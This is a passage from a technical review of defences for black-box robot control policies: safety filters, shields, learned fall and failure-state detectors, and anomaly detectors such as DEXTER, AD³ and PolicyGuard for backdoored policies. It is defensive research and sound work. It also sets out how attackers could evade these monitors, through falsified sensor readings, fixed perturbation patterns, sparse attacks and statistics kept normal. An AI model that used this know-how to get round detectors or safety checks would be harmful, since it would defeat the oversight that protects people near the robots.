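Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the readings. If the attacker changes one reading by 0.05 and σ is 0.1, the action can shift by at most 20% of its range. But if the attacker changes all 384 inputs of the G1's policy by 0.05, ‖δ‖₂ is 0.98 and the limit rises to nearly 100%. Restoring the 20% limit would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2, and the robot could hardly balance with that much noise. With 100 copies per observation, a robot running at 50 steps a second would also need 5,000 queries a second.

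#### Filters that judge actions

A safety filter checks the proposed action instead of the observation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter using the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever. The filter allows an action if the system is certain to remain in this set, and otherwise substitutes one that keeps it there.

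Practical filters approximate this by simulating the next few moments with a model of the dynamics, slowing the system down as it approaches the edge of a known safe set, or computing the largest safe set beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, treat both the main and the backup controller as black boxes. Their design checks commands during operation, which lets them prove it safe without verifying the backup in advance. But such checks must still predict where a command will lead, so unknown dynamics are a bigger obstacle here than a black-box controller.

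Oh and colleagues also prove that a policy trained to its optimum behind a perfect filter eventually earns as much reward as the best safe policy. This theorem is of little use to an owner who cannot retrain, because the frozen policy was not trained with the filter. Earlier studies of control systems found that such a policy may keep attempting the same unsafe action, making the system oscillate between the policy's commands and the filter's corrections.

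Filters such as shields work better against displaced states than against false observations. In the water-tank example, the shield keeps the valve closed at 94 litres or more, because opening it can add six litres. If the tank really holds 95 litres, the shield prevents an overflow however the water got there. But if an attacker makes the sensor report 90 litres instead of 95, the shield allows the valve to open, and the level may reach 101.

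An owner who has only clean recordings and a policy that accepts no extra queries cannot use retraining, smoothing or a model-based filter. The owner can still either process every observation or first detect which ones are adversarial.

### Where the separation breaks down

In practice, the detector and the response often depend on each other, although the shield's formula suggests that an owner could replace either one alone. Xiong and colleagues trained their 2020 recovery policy partly by rewarding it whenever the detector classified a state as safe, so the policy could learn the detector's mistakes. For instance, if the detector wrongly accepts a deep crouch, the recovery policy may learn to crouch. A better detector would then flag the states that the recovery policy brings the robot to. In the sensitivity experiment, the shields for Hopper and the humanoid worked best near the setting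 used to train the recovery policy.

A recovery policy may also put the robot in states that are missing from the detector's training data. A detector trained on recordings of normal walking, for example, has no examples of the wide, braced stance that a balancing policy might adopt. It may keep raising the alarm after the danger has passed, so that the robot never returns to walking. Adding recordings of the recovery policy to the training data would help, but new attacks could still lead to new states. This is one reason Xiong and colleagues offer no guarantee. Both of their components learned only from attacks that their own search had found.

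The value of an alarm depends on the response to it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms that sometimes failed without being attacked. They saved the state of the simulator and the policy throughout each run, then returned to the saved points and tried different responses, 128,340 times in total. In one setting, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which the policy had at least an even chance of succeeding by continuing. When the arm first carried out a short scripted manoeuvre, pausing, releasing any object it held and drawing back, the number rose to 33. But for a policy they had weakened by adding noise to its movements, the same manoeuvre reduced the number of such runs from 51 to 41 out of 87.

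They also calculated when stopping a run and starting again is worthwhile. Successful runs were much more common than failures, and the loss from a reset equalled the running time of about ten successful runs. So even a detector that caught every failure could wrongly stop no more than about 2 to 3% of successful runs before it did more harm than good. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the manoeuvre instead of the reset, the extra loss from the same alarms fell by a factor of 3 to 13, though no detector clearly beat never intervening in the two main settings. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable with one response may therefore be far too high with another.

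Finally, detection and response may rely on the same sensors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared sensing failure can defeat both the check on a command and the fallback. In the shield's formula, the recovery policy π_aux receives the same oₜ as π_o. If an attacker has falsified the tilt reading, a correct alarm switches control to a policy that acts on the same false reading. The recovery policy therefore needs a repaired observation, a sensor that the attacker cannot reach, or a manoeuvre that is safe without the falsified reading.

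## Learning to recognise states from which the controller fails

If an attacker can shove a robot but cannot falsify its readings, a recovery policy can rely on those readings. The defender then needs a detector that recognises states from which the original policy will fail. Xiong and colleagues built such a detector in 2020 without equations for the dynamics or access to the policy's weights. They provoked failures in a simulator and trained a classifier to recognise the states that lead to them.

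This detector flags states from which the controller fails, whatever the cause. Ideally it raises an alarm after an accidental stumble that the policy can't handle, but not after a shove that it can. It offers no protection against false observations, because an attacker can report a safe posture.

### Turning a safety rule into a number

A simulation shows whether a robot fell, but a defender who is searching for failures also wants to know how close it came to falling. Xiong and colleagues therefore turn each safety rule into a number, L, that is positive when the rule holds. The simulated ant is safe as long as the height of its body, z, stays above 0.26, so for the ant:

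L(s) = z − 0.26

A run counts as unsafe if it breaks the rule even once, so its score is the lowest value L reaches. If the ant's height goes from 0.55 to 0.40, 0.31 and 0.24, the values of L are 0.29, 0.14, 0.05 and −0.02. The run scores −0.02, which is a failure. A run whose lowest height is 0.27 scores 0.01, a near miss worth exploring further.

When a rule joins two conditions with "and", both must hold, so L is the smaller of their two numbers. The one-legged Hopper must keep its height above 0.8 and its pitch, p, between −1 and 1 radian:

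L(s) = min(z − 0.8, 1 − |p|)

At a height of 1.10 and a pitch of 0.9, the two numbers are 0.30 and 0.10, so L is 0.10. For "or", one condition is enough, so L is the larger number. Suppose a rule allowed the ant to lie down if it was barely moving, by requiring a height above 0.26 or a speed below 0.1. At a height of 0.24 and a speed of 0.04, the numbers are −0.02 and 0.06, so L is 0.06 and the ant is safe.

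The method is simple, but its results depend on how the defender writes the rule. The formula for Hopper compares a height with an angle, so measuring height in centimetres instead of metres could change the direction of the search. Yes-or-no conditions also give the search little guidance. For example, HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, is unsafe if certain joints touch the ground, but the rule treats a joint just above the ground the same as one high in the air.

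### Searching for displacements that lead to a fall

The search begins with a normal, safe run of the original policy. At each state along this run, the defender displaces the robot by at most ε, lets the policy continue from there, and records the lowest value of L. If that value is negative, the displacement is a successful attack.

Trying displacements at random wastes most of the simulations. Xiong and colleagues instead use Bayesian optimisation, which Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes as a way to optimise functions that take a long time to evaluate. It uses the results so far to build a cheap statistical model of the expensive function. Here the model, called a Gaussian process, predicts the value of L for each displacement not yet tried, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. The search then chooses the displacement with the highest expected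 improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(L_best − L(x), 0)]

Suppose L_best, the lowest value found so far, is 0.05. The model predicts 0.06 for displacement A, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.10 for displacement B, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A has the lower prediction, but it is almost certain not to cause a fall, which requires a value below zero. B has about a 16% chance of causing one. The expected improvement is about 0.0008 for A and 0.020 for B, so the search tries B next and updates the model with the result. Xiong and colleagues choose 30 of their 40 tries at each state this way.

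*Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018) had already used the technique to find controller failures. According to Xiong and colleagues, that paper varied conditions such as the initial state and the goal, whereas their search can displace the robot at any step of a run.

Bayesian optimisation works best with fewer than 20 variables, according to Frazier, but the humanoid's observation contains 44 readings. Xiong and colleagues therefore search twice, first over all the readings. They then train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the body is higher than 0.9. A reading is important if questions about it sort mixed groups of states into groups that are mostly safe or mostly unsafe. The second search varies only the most important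 readings, which were the top nine (20%) for the humanoid.

This makes the second search more efficient, but it also narrows what the detector can learn. The random forest ranks the readings by their role in failures that the first search found. If the humanoid is also vulnerable to a change in one of the other 35 readings, and the first search missed it, the second search will miss it too, but an attacker could still exploit it.

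### Training the detector and the recovery policy

Each simulation supplies many training examples. If a run stays safe, Xiong and colleagues label all its states safe. If it ends in a violation, they label every state after the successful displacement unsafe. For example, if a small shove at step 200 makes the robot fall at step 500, the detector has 300 examples of unsafe states, including many in which the robot still seems to be walking normally.

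This labelling can give an early warning. If the simulation has no randomness, it is also correct, since the policy goes on to fail from each of those states. But the detector receives an observation, which leaves out part of the state, so two states that produce the same observation can have opposite labels. The "safe" labels also depend on when the simulation stops. A robot that would have fallen at step 1,020 counts as safe if the run ends at step 1,000.

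The detector is an ordinary classifier. It is a random forest of 100 trees for Hopper and a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 units for the other systems. It computes one score for "safe" and one for "unsafe" and chooses the label with the higher score.

The recovery policy is trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator. Its reward is L plus 1 if the detector classifies the state as safe, and L alone if not. For an ant at a height of 0.31, the reward is 1.05 if the detector classifies the state as safe and 0.05 if not, so the classification affects the reward much more than a change of a few hundredths in height does. The policy gets no reward for walking forwards, because the original policy will do that once it is back in control.

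### What the experiments found

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on 20 combinations of a task and a trained policy. Fifteen used the PyBullet robots. The other five used an F-16 model that has to stay within its flight limits, an inverted pendulum, a large helicopter, and platoons of four and eight cars that must keep a safe distance apart. The benchmarks for these five already specified how far the starting state could vary, so Xiong and colleagues used those ranges instead of choosing their own ε.

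In the table below, "attacks stopped" is the share of attacks on the original policy that the shield prevented from ending in a violation. The last column gives the reduction in the number of failures found when a new search targeted the shielded robot.

| System (number of policies) | Failures, random search | Failures, directed search | Attacks stopped | Reduction in a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
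| Hopper (3) | 0.41–1.71% | 1.97–5.27% | 91.4–97.9% | 28.0–48.2% |
| HalfCheetah (6) | 0.36–4.40% | 4.68–14.54% | 88.2–97.9% | 34.5–67.3% |
| Ant (5) | 0.17–5.79% | 1.26–14.83% | 82.6–96.0% | 66.2–94.0% |
| Humanoid (1) | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| F-16 (1) | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum, car platoons and helicopter (4) | 0.00–0.72% | 0.26–8.72% | 100% | 94.7–100% |

The directed search found more failures than the random search in every case, but the size of the advantage varied widely. For the pendulum, the failure rate rose from 0.03% to 8.72%, while for one Hopper policy it rose only from 1.71% to 1.97%. The comparison is fair for the PyBullet robots, where both searches used about 40,000 simulations. However, it counts every failing simulation, and a directed search tends to return to places where it has already found failures. Training the detector on thirty failures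 from almost the same displacement is little more useful than training it on one.

The shield stopped between 82.6% and 100% of the attacks. The text gives this as the range for the PyBullet robots, but the highest figure for them in the paper's results is 97.9%. Only the pendulum, the platoons and the helicopter reached 100%. Hopper and HalfCheetah also have identical success rates for the three training algorithms they share (91.4% for A2C, 97.8% for PPO and 97.9% for TRPO). This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the figures for these two robots deserve some caution.

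The shield had a modest effect on performance. Xiong and colleagues ran each system 1,000 times with and without it, starting from random states within ε of a normal run, and report an average change in return of 5.78%. Very few random displacements cause a failure, so this is roughly the shield's effect when nobody is attacking. The shield can even raise the return of poorly trained policies. One such policy on HalfCheetah had a higher return when the recovery policy took over more often, because the robot fell less.

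### How good was the detector?

The success rates measure the detector and the recovery policy together. Xiong and colleagues report no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the detector alone, although their appendix describes its architecture and the effect of varying its sensitivity. If a humanoid falls despite the shield, the reader cannot tell whether the detector missed the danger, the alarm came too late, or the recovery policy chose badly.

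The success rates limit how many runs the detector can have missed entirely. The original policy fails from every state in this test, so a run should be able to end safely only if the detector raises at least one alarm. For the humanoid, it must therefore have raised an alarm in at least 91.9% of the attacked runs, assuming that the simulation repeats exactly. The success rates don't limit false alarms in the same way, because a detector that raised an alarm at every step would also pass this test, and the success rate would then depend entirely on the recovery policy.

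The shield may also have been tested on attacks it was trained on, since Xiong and colleagues do not describe holding any out for testing. The new search is a harder test because it looks for whatever still makes the shielded robot fail, and the shield does much less well on it for some robots. The shield stopped 91.9% of the attacks on the original humanoid policy, but the new search still found 77% as many failures as before, which lowers the success rate of directed attacks in the table from 2.00% to about 1.54%. For one Hopper policy, the shield stopped 97.8% of the original attacks but reduced failures in the new search by only 28.0%.

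There are two possible explanations. The new search may have concentrated on the few kinds of failure that the shield could not prevent. Or the shielded robot may fail in states that were safe before, for example because an unnecessary alarm hands control to the recovery policy at a bad moment. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct. The reduction in the new search is the more relevant figure for an owner who expects an attacker to study the finished system, because that attacker, like the new search, would target the robot with its shield on.

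### Failures belong to a particular policy

The detector learns which states are dangerous for the policy that the defender tested. To see how much this matters, Xiong and colleagues took the states that led one policy to fail and started other policies for the same robot from them. On Hopper, 98% of the states that led the PPO policy to fail also made the A2C policy fail, but only 13% of those that led the A2C policy to fail did the same to the PPO policy. A detector built for the A2C policy would therefore raise many unnecessary alarms if the owner switched to the PPO policy. On HalfCheetah, failures generally carried over less often between policies.

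A policy update from the supplier can thus make the detector obsolete, even if the robot and its surroundings stay the same. The owner would then have to repeat the search and the training. Similarly, *SafeFall*, which predicts falls of the G1, needed a newly trained predictor when its developers switched to a walking controller with a different gait.

These results also suggest that a state can be recoverable even when several policies fail from it. Each of the other ant policies also failed from more than 78% of the states that led to failure for the ant policy trained with an algorithm called DDPG. The shield still stopped 94.3% of the attacks on the DDPG policy, so most of those states were evidently recoverable for a policy trained to recover from them. Some states may still be beyond rescue, and Xiong and colleagues give the example of a robot with so much forward momentum that it will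 fall whatever it does next.

An alarm is useful only if the original policy would fail and the recovery policy would succeed. If both would fail, the alarm comes too late to prevent the fall, and if only the recovery policy would fail, the alarm causes the fall. The labels in the 2020 study show only whether the original policy fails. A defender with a simulator could run both policies from each state and train the detector to raise an alarm only where switching to the recovery policy would help. This would take roughly twice as many simulations.

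### Better labels

Later detectors differ most from the 2020 design in how they label states. *SafeFall* was trained on 65,536 simulated runs of the G1 and validated on another 16,384. Its developers applied a random mixture of disturbances to the robot rather than searching for the smallest harmful displacement. The disturbances were pushes, slips, trips, sensor noise, delays and altered physical properties. Some pushes changed the speed of the robot's torso by as much as two metres per second.

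They then divided each run that ended in a fall into three parts. The first two-thirds count as safe, even if the robot is already unsteady, and the last fraction of a second before it hits the ground counts as falling. The predictor does not learn from the states in between, where it is unclear whether the robot could still recover. For example, if the robot hits the ground after three seconds, the first two seconds are labelled safe, the last 0.2 seconds are labelled falling, and the 0.8 seconds in between are left out.

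Leaving out the ambiguous states reduced false alarms and gave earlier warning. When the label changed from safe to falling 0.2 seconds before impact and the developers used every state, the predictor wrongly flagged 0.35% of stable states and gave 0.18 seconds' warning. Without the ambiguous states, it wrongly flagged 0.06% and gave 0.41 seconds' warning. When the developers used every state but labelled the whole final third of each run as falling, the warning time grew to 1.22 seconds, but the false-alarm rate rose to 4.1%. Xiong and colleagues label states unsafe from the moment of the displacement, which is often earlier still, so their detector may well have had more false alarms than a reader would guess from the modest change in return.

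The predictor in *SafeFall*, by contrast, raises an alarm only once a fall is, in the developers' view, unavoidable. A second policy then arranges the robot's limbs to protect its head, hands and motors. A late but reliable alarm is enough for this, but a recovery policy that has to keep the robot on its feet needs to take over sooner.

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* therefore changes the question. Its monitor estimates whether the recovery policy could still save the robot, regardless of which policy is currently in control. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

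V(s) = probability that π_aux, starting from s, does not bring the robot to a stable standing position

The G1 has three seconds, or 150 steps, to reach that position. If the recovery policy succeeds in 800 of 1,000 simulations from the same state, V is 0.2. The monitor hands over control when V rises above a threshold set well below the level at which recovery becomes unlikely. Simulating a state many times takes a lot of computation, so the researchers do it for only a small set of states. For the rest, they train the monitor so that its estimate at one step is consistent with what happens over the next few steps. They prove that this shortcut errs on the side of caution by slightly underestimating the chance of recovery.

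The labels don't depend on the original policy, so the owner of a black-box policy can build the monitor without running the policy in a simulator, and doesn't have to rebuild the monitor when the policy is updated. The owner still needs a simulator of the robot and a recovery policy more robust than the original. The monitor may also interrupt the original policy during a movement that the original policy can handle but the recovery policy can't, such as a fast turn.

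Labels also go out of date if the defender takes them from old records. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used logs from the training of a simulated humanoid's policy, which recorded whether it fell from each starting position. They then retested 10,658 of these positions with the finished policy. The outcome changed for 7.9% of them. More than half of the recorded failures no longer ended in a fall, while 406 positions that had been safe now led to a fall. Most earlier evaluations had treated the old outcomes as correct. An owner who builds a detector from a supplier's test reports could make the same mistake if the reports describe an earlier version of the policy.

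Xu and colleagues' results also show how hard it is to predict a fall from the robot's starting position alone. They trained a world model, a learned simulator, to predict how each run would unfold, and used it to rank the starting positions by how likely the robot seemed to fall. Averaged over all possible thresholds, about 21% of the positions the model flagged led to a fall, compared with 7% for a random ranking. A detector on a running robot has an easier task, since it gets a new observation at every step and the signs usually become clearer as the fall approaches, though they may not be clear until it is too late to recover.

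Other detectors work directly from camera images. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) computes in advance the states from which a vision-based controller fails and uses them to label images automatically. A detector trained on these images can then trigger a fallback controller during operation, as in the earlier *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023). The labels depend on whether the whole system fails, so an image that the controller misreads harmlessly isn't labelled dangerous.

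Such detectors also differ in how much access to the controller they need. *SMARLA* (2023) predicts safety violations with a monitor trained on the results of testing a policy. It calls this approach black-box, but the monitor needs the policy's Q-values, which a supplier may not provide.

### Failures that the search missed

A detector trained on failures can learn only from those that the search has found, and different searches find different ones. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) tested a well-trained policy for landing a simulated spacecraft, varying the force applied to the craft at the start of each run. It compared three methods of finding forces that made the landing fail. An evolutionary search repeatedly altered the most harmful forces found so far, while a fuzzing search favoured forces whose effects were highly sensitive to small changes. Each of these found distinct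 clusters of failures. Random testing instead showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the force pushed the craft down and to the right.

A detector trained on the clusters alone might therefore miss many of the failures that random testing revealed. This is a particular concern for the 2020 method because it relies heavily on a single directed search. Its ten random tries at each state add some variety, but the second search varies only the selected readings.

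Xu and colleagues tried to measure variety directly. They counted a failure as new only if its starting position differed from those of all the failures already in the training log, and they grouped the new failures by how the run unfolded. For the humanoid, they compared how torso height changed over time. Their world model selected 50 positions to test in the real simulator. On average, the best version found 21.5 new failures of the humanoid, whereas 50 random positions would produce about three failures at the usual rate. The best competing method found 17.6, and the difference was not statistically significant.

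The world model could help an owner who has a slow simulator, because it tests most positions using its own predictions and only the most promising are run in the simulator. But it learns from the step-by-step log of the policy's training, which someone who buys a finished controller usually won't have. An owner without that log would have to record a similar one, with enough failures to learn from. Even for the humanoid, Xu and colleagues' 12,000 runs included only 836 failures, or about 7%.

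A search can also find failures that would never happen to a real robot. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* warns against simply placing a simulated humanoid in a new position, because even a small shift can push a foot into the floor. The simulator may then produce enormous, unrealistic forces that make the robot fall. The warning is general and does not mention the 2020 study, but Xiong and colleagues started their simulations directly from displaced states, so some of the failures they found may have been artefacts of the simulator, especially for robots with feet on the ground.

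The newer method physically moves the robot to unfamiliar states. It first trains the monitor on what happens from a narrow range of starting positions. A second policy, the explorer, then moves or pushes the robot towards states where the monitor's estimate is uncertain, while avoiding those from which the robot clearly can't recover. The recovery policy takes over in these new states, and the outcomes become further training data. This repeats until the explorer finds few new states or a fixed number of rounds is complete.

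The explorer will still miss some states, so the monitor treats any state as unrecoverable if its estimate of the chance of recovery is too uncertain, even if that estimate is high. This protects the robot from confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but it also causes some alarms when there is no evidence that the robot is about to fall, only a lack of similar training data.

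## Detecting departures from normal operation

A detector can learn from clean recordings alone, which suits an owner who has no simulator and so cannot provoke thousands of falls to train it on. It compares each new observation with a prediction based on the recordings and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Unlike a classifier of dangerous states, such a detector can catch a false observation, but it also flags harmless events that are unusual.

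### Scoring the difference

Suppose a walking robot's body rises and falls slightly with each stride, so that its height sensor reads 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.90 metres, over and over. A simple model of normal operation predicts that each reading will equal the one four steps earlier. In the clean recordings this prediction is typically wrong by 0.005 metres, because no two strides are identical. The detector can therefore use the score:

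scoreₜ = |oₜ − ôₜ| / σ

Here ôₜ is the predicted reading and σ is the typical error of 0.005. Four steps might look like this:

| Step | Predicted height | Received height | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.883 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.896 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.880 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.8 |

The reading at step 7 is abnormal for that point in the stride, although 0.88 metres is a normal height for this robot at other points. A detector that only checked whether each height lay between 0.87 and 0.93 metres would miss it.

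Every detector trained on clean data has a model of normal operation, a score and a threshold. These detectors differ mainly in what the model describes, which can be the next observation, the shape of a longer series of readings, the controller's actions, or the way those actions change when somebody alters the input. The detector that Xiong and colleagues built in 2022 scores a sequence of observations by a network's error in reconstructing it.

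### How to read an AUROC

Most studies report a detector's accuracy as an AUROC (or AUC), the measure from 0.5 to 1 used earlier for PolicyGuard and ActProbe. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

Suppose four clean steps score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 2.0, and three attacked steps score 0.5, 1.5 and 8.0. There are twelve ways to pair an attacked step with a clean one. The attacked score of 0.5 is higher than one clean score, 1.5 is higher than three, and 8.0 is higher than all four. The attacked step therefore has the higher score in eight of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

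The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of attacked steps caught against the share of clean steps wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. For example, a threshold of 1 catches two of the three attacked steps and flags one of the four clean ones, while a threshold of 3 catches one attacked step and flags no clean ones. The area under the curve is again 0.67.

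The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying the highest score by ten would not change it. It also averages over thresholds that no owner would use, including those that flag half of all clean steps. A high AUROC shows that the scores contain information about the attack, but the owner still has to check how many attacks the detector catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

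### Predicting the next observation

Lin and colleagues developed Visual Foresight, an early detector for trained policies, in 2017. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) describes how it works in video games. A network predicts the current frame from several earlier frames and the actions taken in them. The policy then receives both the predicted frame and the real one, and the detector compares the action probabilities the policy outputs for each. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the game continues with the action the policy chose for the predicted frame. The method therefore requires an extra query to the policy at every step, and the supplier must share the policy's output probabilities.

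Tekgul and Marchal built their own version and tested it on Pong, where the final score ranges from −21 to 21. When an attacker computed a new change for every frame, the undefended policy lost 21–0 and the defended one won 21–0. But the defended policy still lost 21–0 when the attacker added one pattern, computed in advance, to every frame. Two other such patterns lowered its average score to about zero.

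A likely reason is that the earlier frames contained the same pattern, so the network predicted a frame that contained it too. Tekgul and Marchal point out that the method depends on how accurate the predictions are and where the threshold is set. A low threshold can cause many false alarms in games without an attack.

#### A learned substitute for the dynamics

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, detect out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the training data. Their detector learns from clean transitions, each consisting of an observation, the action that followed and the next observation. It compares the predicted observation directly with the real one, so it needs no probabilities or extra queries.

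They train five neural networks, each on a different random resample of these transitions. For every reading, a network gives the most likely next value and a measure of how much it may vary. The detector draws 200 possible next observations from each network and compares all 1,000 with the observation that actually arrives. For each one, it computes the average squared error over the n readings:

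d = (1/n) Σᵢ (ôᵢ − oᵢ)²

If a prediction misses three readings by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, then d is 0.001. The detector combines the 1,000 values of d into a single score. Haider and colleagues note that the way it combines them affects its sensitivity. If it used the smallest value, it would raise an alarm only when every prediction was wrong, whereas with the largest, one bad prediction could raise an alarm.

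The five networks learn to approximate the hidden dynamics. Learned models quickly become inaccurate when they predict many steps ahead, but this detector only has to predict one. For a robot that receives fifty observations a second, it needs 250 network evaluations a second, none of which run the policy. The networks are reliable only in situations like those in the recordings, so an owner could not safely use them to predict what would happen if the robot tried an unfamiliar recovery movement.

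In one example, Haider and colleagues applied an extra force to a simulated robot arm after 50 steps, and the error of most predictions rose as soon as the force began. According to the summary of the wider results in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), the method beat its rivals in almost all tests with changed dynamics, such as altered gravity, and tied with the best earlier detector in tests with sensor noise.

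#### What prediction errors leave out

A false reading that lasts one step normally produces two prediction errors. The first occurs when the false reading arrives and differs from the prediction. The second occurs one step later, because the detector has used the false reading to predict the next one. If the attacker instead keeps adding the same amount to the readings, the predictions soon shift by that amount too. The error may then appear only at the first attacked step, or not at all if the attack began before the detector was switched on.

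A shove also makes the next observation differ from the prediction, so the alarm doesn't distinguish a shove from a false reading.

Haider and colleagues also expect a minor disturbance to leave the policy's performance unchanged and need no alarm, and a severe one to harm performance and need one. This is sensible for wear or a change of load, but it can fail for a deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for a very small change in the readings that severely affects the policy's behaviour.

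*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) raises the further objection that the method of Haider and colleagues cannot identify when a robot is in trouble because it has reached a state it rarely encountered in training, rather than because its environment has changed. A robot lying on its side obeys the same physics as a standing one, so a good model may predict its next reading correctly even though the policy has not learned to get up. The paper's own detector covers both cases. It uses a generative network trained on transitions and sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method based on the scores of held-out clean data.

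### Patterns over longer stretches

Many real faults persist. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which distorts every image in much the same way. They argue that detectors based on one-step predictions are unlikely to flag such errors, and that the problem did not appear in earlier tests because those tests used noise that was independent from one step to the next.

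Their own tests use noise with a memory:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Yₜ is the error in a reading, εₜ is a new random contribution, and φ is the fraction of the previous error that remains. With φ = 0.95, an error of 0.04 metres in the robot's height becomes about 0.038 metres at the next step. If the predictor carries the old error forward, it misses the next reading by only about 0.002 metres. In the walking robot example, this miss gives a score of 0.4, lower than the scores of most clean steps.

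The effect can be calculated in general. Let s be the standard deviation of the errors. A predictor that carries each error forward is then wrong by Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁, which has a standard deviation of:

s√(2(1 − φ))

If errors have standard deviation s and the correlation between successive errors is φ, the difference between successive errors has a standard deviation of 1.41s when they are independent, but only 0.32s when φ is 0.95. Errors of the same size then produce step-to-step changes less than a quarter as large, which makes them harder to detect. Nasvytis and colleagues also test noise in which each error depends on the one two steps earlier. Neighbouring errors are then unrelated, so a predictor that uses only the previous step cannot distinguish this noise from independent noise.

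DEXTER, the detector built by Nasvytis and colleagues, describes a series of readings with a long list of statistics. These include the highest, lowest and middle values, the number of peaks, the strength of different frequencies, and the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the value some steps before. For the smudged lens, the individual values may look normal while the autocorrelation is far too high. They chose a broad set of statistics because a defender doesn't know in advance which ones a disturbance will change.

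DEXTER uses isolation forests to turn the statistics into a score. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random points, for instance into series with more than seven peaks and those with seven or fewer. A series with very unusual statistics takes fewer splits to separate from the rest than an ordinary one does, and fewer splits give a higher score.

Nasvytis and colleagues applied the noise to the observations in some tests and to the true state in others. They report that DEXTER reliably detected the disturbances and outperformed the best existing detectors, including the five-network method. A variant, DEXTER+C, adds up the scores over time and needed fewer steps to reach a decision. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still used both DEXTER and prediction error as baselines for a new detector.

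Statistics such as autocorrelation require a series of readings. Collecting fifty readings from the G1 takes one second, and a humanoid that is pushed hard can fall in that time. The disturbances in these tests were also random, whereas an attacker who knows which statistics a detector uses can try to keep them normal, as Franzmeyer and colleagues showed with attacks built to resemble clean data.

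### Watching the controller's actions

A policy's actions can make an attack easier to detect even when they contain no information beyond its observations, because they leave out changes in the observations that don't affect what the robot does. In a video game, for example, the detector can track a handful of possible actions instead of thousands of pixels.

Tekgul and Marchal noticed that a policy's actions follow one another in regular patterns, which attacks disrupt. Their detector, AD³, builds a table of how often each action follows each other action in clean games. During a new game, it builds a second table and measures how much it differs from the first.

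Suppose that after moving left, a policy normally moves left again 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. Under attack, it moves left or right equally often. One common measure of the difference between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

A table based on a few actions is unreliable, so AD³ ignores the start of each game. It takes its threshold from a second set of clean games and raises an alarm only if the divergence stays clearly above this threshold for some time.

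Tekgul and Marchal tested five attacks on policies trained with three different algorithms. In Pong, AD³ detected every attack without a false alarm. In the game Freeway, it did so in 12 of the 15 combinations of attack and policy. It was less effective in Breakout, where an attacked policy often loses before it has taken enough actions for AD³ to detect the attack.

In another experiment, AD³ stopped a game of Pong as soon as it raised an alarm. The policy then lost none of its ten games against any of the five attacks, whereas one fixed pattern had beaten Visual Foresight in all ten. However, the experiment counted a stopped game as not lost, which is fair for Pong, where a player can refuse to continue, but not for a walking robot.

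AD³ assumes that the attack continues throughout the game. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker could interfere less often, which would do less damage but might escape detection, or could attack at just a few well-chosen moments. The method also requires a short list of possible actions. Even three positions for each of the G1's 29 joints would give about 69 trillion combinations, far too many for an owner to learn from recordings which normally follows which.

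### PolicyGuard

Guo and Huang designed PolicyGuard for backdoored policies with either discrete or continuous actions. It scores each step by how much its observation and action together differ from the clean recordings, given the episode so far.

#### From recordings to a score

PolicyGuard begins with 20,000 clean episodes. A recurrent neural network reads each episode one step at a time and condenses the latest observation, the latest action and the earlier history into a list of numbers, h. A Gaussian process, the same kind of statistical model that guided the search for harmful shoves, then learns to predict the episode's final reward from these lists. It also gives a measure of uncertainty for each prediction, the posterior variance.

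PolicyGuard discards the predicted reward and uses the variance as its score. The variance depends on how similar the current step is to clean ones, where similarity falls with distance:

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2γ²)

The constant γ sets how quickly the variance rises with distance from the clean data. With a single clean step and no noise, the variance at a new step is 1 − k². If the new step is 0.1γ away from the clean one, k is 0.995 and the variance is 0.01. If it is 2γ away, k is 0.135 and the variance is 0.98, so the model's prediction there is almost as uncertain as it would be with no data.

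The recordings contain up to four million steps, and an exact calculation would require a table comparing every step with every other, with 16 trillion entries. Guo and Huang therefore summarise the clean steps by a few hundred representative points, called inducing points, which the model places during training. The score of a step x is then:

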